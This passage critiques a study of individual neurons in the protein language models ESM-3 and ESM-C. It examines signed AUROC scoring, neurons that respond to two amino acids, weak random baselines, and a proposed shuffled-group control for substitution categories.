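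However, the comparison may favor ESM-3. Pomerants and colleagues made helix breakers a separate concept partly because they had noticed ESM-3 neurons that respond to G and P. If ESM-C has neurons for another pair of amino acids that isn't on the list of concepts, the study would miss them. The models also differ in size and training sequences, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from structure. A stronger test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with structural data and one without.

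### Neurons that oppose the correct answer

The researchers also averaged the importance scores of all neurons with an AUROC above 0.75, grouped by type of concept. In ESM-3, neurons selective for groups of similar amino acids mattered most in early layers, and neurons for single amino acids contributed more in later ones. In ESM-C, both types mattered most in the middle layers, and single-amino-acid neurons also contributed strongly in the final layer.

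In both models, repeat neurons often had negative importance, which Pomerants and colleagues describe as an inhibitory role. This inhibition appears in middle layers where induction heads promote the correct answer, so these neurons may keep the model from becoming too confident. The study does not test this explanation directly. The importance scores are gradient-based estimates, and a group average can hide individual neurons with the opposite effect.

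An inhibitory neuron can have positive activations. Neuron 2224 in layer 24 of ESM-C has positive activations on repeat tokens, but whether it raises or lowers the probability of the correct amino acid depends on its output vector and on how later layers use it.

### What the sign rule changed

Pomerants and colleagues show example neurons with both signs. The table gives their signed scores and plain AUROCs. For neurons with mostly negative activations on the concept, the plain AUROC is 1 minus the signed score. Layer 0 is the first layer.

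| Neuron | Concept | Activations on the concept | Signed score | Plain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3, layer 19, neuron 3434 | D, E, N | positive | 0.963 | 0.963 |
| ESM-C, layer 0, neuron 2615 | D, E, N | negative | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| ESM-3, layer 0, neuron 125 | start token | negative | 1.0 | 0 |
| ESM-C, layer 24, neuron 2127 | start token | negative | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| ESM-3, layer 35, neuron 3011 | aromatic ring (F, H, W, Y) | positive | 0.963 | 0.963 |
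| ESM-C, layer 7, neuron 907 | hydrogen donor (K, R, W) | positive | 0.995 | 0.995 |

The first two neurons detect the same three amino acids, and the second separates them from the rest slightly better. But plain AUROC would put the two neurons at opposite ends of the scale.

A researcher using plain AUROC would not report neuron 2615 with a score of 0.012, because the matching step would give it whichever label scored highest. Suppose its activations on the other 17 amino acids do not depend on which one is present, and all 20 are equally common. The best label for it among the amino-acid concepts would then be "non-polar". The 10 non-polar amino acids all have higher activations than D, E and N and are on a par with the 7 remaining polar ones, so the plain AUROC is

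(3 × 1 + 7 × ½) ÷ 10 = 0.65

A near-perfect detector of D, E and N would score as a mediocre detector of non-polar amino acids. Its score would fall below the 0.75 cut-off, which would exclude it from the later analyses.

A perfect score does not always identify a single best label. Neuron 125, for example, has strongly negative activations on the start token, moderately negative ones on the end token and positive ones on ordinary amino acids. If this pattern holds in every protein, "start token" and "start or end token" both score 1. The stronger activations on the start token suggest that it is the better label, but AUROC ignores the size of activations, and Pomerants and colleagues do not say how they break ties between concepts.

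These examples don't show how often the sign rule matters, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and didn't compare signed and unsigned scores across all 6,904 neurons. Since training can produce either version of a gated neuron, about half of the neurons that respond to one concept with one sign should have negative activations for it.

### Neurons for two amino acids

Pomerants and colleagues found many neurons, which they call bidirectional, that have strong positive activations on one amino acid and strong negative activations on another. Neuron 788 in layer 8 of ESM-3 has positive activations on phenylalanine (F) and negative ones on tyrosine (Y). Neuron 2105 in the first layer of ESM-C has positive activations on threonine (T) and negative ones on serine (S). The amino acids in each pair are chemically similar and often replace each other in evolution.

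One label describes only half of what such a neuron does. Suppose neuron 788 has an activation of about +3 on F, −3 on Y and close to 0 on the other 18 amino acids, all equally common. Its scores would be:

| Concept | Plain AUROC | Signed score | AUROC of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1 | 1 | 0.974 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.974 |
| F or Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The signed score detects both responses, but the matching step keeps only one label. With real data, a small difference in how consistently the neuron responds to F and Y would determine which label is kept. Plain AUROC and a list of top activations would both identify F and miss Y.

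The neuron activates positively on phenylalanine (F) and negatively on tyrosine (Y), which pushes the model's representations of these two similar amino acids apart. The absolute-value score would hide this by labeling the neuron "F or Y". Scoring the two signs separately describes the neuron best, because it gives each sign its own label.

The method of choosing neurons may have made bidirectional neurons especially common. In the altered proteins, F becomes Y and Y becomes F, so neuron 788's activation would switch sign at those positions. A large change in activation tends to produce a large importance score, whereas a neuron that responds equally to F and Y would barely react to the swap itself. The scrambling test suggests that most of the selected neurons do not depend on this alteration, but there are no separate results for bidirectional neurons.

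An unknown number of the neurons labeled with a single amino acid therefore respond to two. Reporting the best concept for each activation sign would identify them.

### A baseline close to 0.5

The baseline is each neuron's best AUROC when random sets of tokens replace the concepts. With this many tokens, it is only slightly above 0.5. For a concept with 1,000 tokens and 99,000 others, the standard error at chance level is 0.009. The highest of 165 independent random scores is typically about 2.7 standard errors above the average, or 0.52. The baseline should be even lower in the actual data. If the 3,000 proteins average 200 tokens, a typical amino acid occurs about 30,000 times, which gives a standard error of 0.0017 and a best random score of around 0.51.

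According to the paper, the baseline is computed "in the same manner" as the real scores, which suggests that the sign rule applies to both. If the baseline did not use the sign rule, it would change by only a few thousandths. The paper gives no method for counting ties between activations, but exact ties should be rare in a gated MLP with a smooth nonlinearity, so how they are counted should matter even less.

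The larger problem is that any neuron that responds differently to different amino acids, however arbitrarily, will beat the baseline, because a random set of tokens contains all 20 amino acids in roughly their usual proportions. Scoring far above 0.51 therefore shows that a neuron is sensitive to which token is present, but not that it follows a biologically meaningful category.

### A harder baseline

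A neuron whose activation depends only on the amino acid always gets a perfect signed score for some amino acid, even if its 20 different values are assigned at random. The amino acid with the highest value outranks every other token, so its plain AUROC is 1, and the one with the lowest value has an AUROC of 0. The signed score is 1 for the amino acid with the highest value if that value is positive, and for the one with the lowest value if all the values are negative.

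Real activations vary with context, which lowers the score, but not by much. Suppose all 20 amino acids are equally common, their average activations come from a normal distribution, and context adds normally distributed variation around each average. If half of the total variance comes from the amino acid and half from context, the amino acid with the highest average typically has an AUROC of about 0.87. If only a quarter comes from the amino acid, the AUROC is still about 0.77, which passes the paper's cut-off.

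This may partly explain why early-layer neurons score highest. In the first layer, the MLP's input still consists largely of the token's own embedding, so most neurons there will distinguish between amino acids. Even an untrained model would probably have high scores in its first layer. Applying the same procedure to an untrained copy of each model would show how much of the pattern comes from training.

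A better baseline for the substitution groups would shuffle the 20 amino acid letters and apply the same shuffle to all 110 groups. If D became W, E became G and N became L, the group "D, E, N" would become "W, G, L". The shuffle keeps the number of groups, their sizes and their overlaps but removes their biological meaning. If the real groups matched many more neurons, or matched them with higher scores, than hundreds of shuffled versions did, the neurons' selectivity would reflect evolutionary similarity.

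The test matters most for pairs, because 46 of the 190 possible pairs of amino acids are substitution groups. A neuron that responds to two amino acids chosen at random therefore has a 24% chance of matching a group exactly. For three amino acids, the chance is 41 in 1,140, or 3.6%. Neurons 3434 and 2615, which both respond to D, E and N, are thus better evidence of a biological category than a neuron that responds to a pair would be, though the researchers picked them from thousands of neurons.

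Differences between layers in ESM-3 also support the biological categories. Neurons for groups of similar amino acids matter most in early layers, while neurons for single amino acids matter most in later ones. Arbitrary labels would not obviously produce this pattern, though a comparison with shuffled groups would be a more direct test.

A large drop from a neuron's best signed score to its best plain AUROC indicates that the neuron responds negatively to a specific concept, which neither baseline can show. For example, a neuron with an activation of −4 on D and values near zero, unrelated to the amino acid, on everything else has a best signed score of 1. Its best plain AUROC among the amino-acid concepts is only about 0.55, for "non-polar". An arbitrary neuron with a different activation for each amino acid would score 1 on both measures, and only its label would change. Pomerants and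 colleagues have released their code, data and results, so other researchers could compare the two scores for all the neurons.
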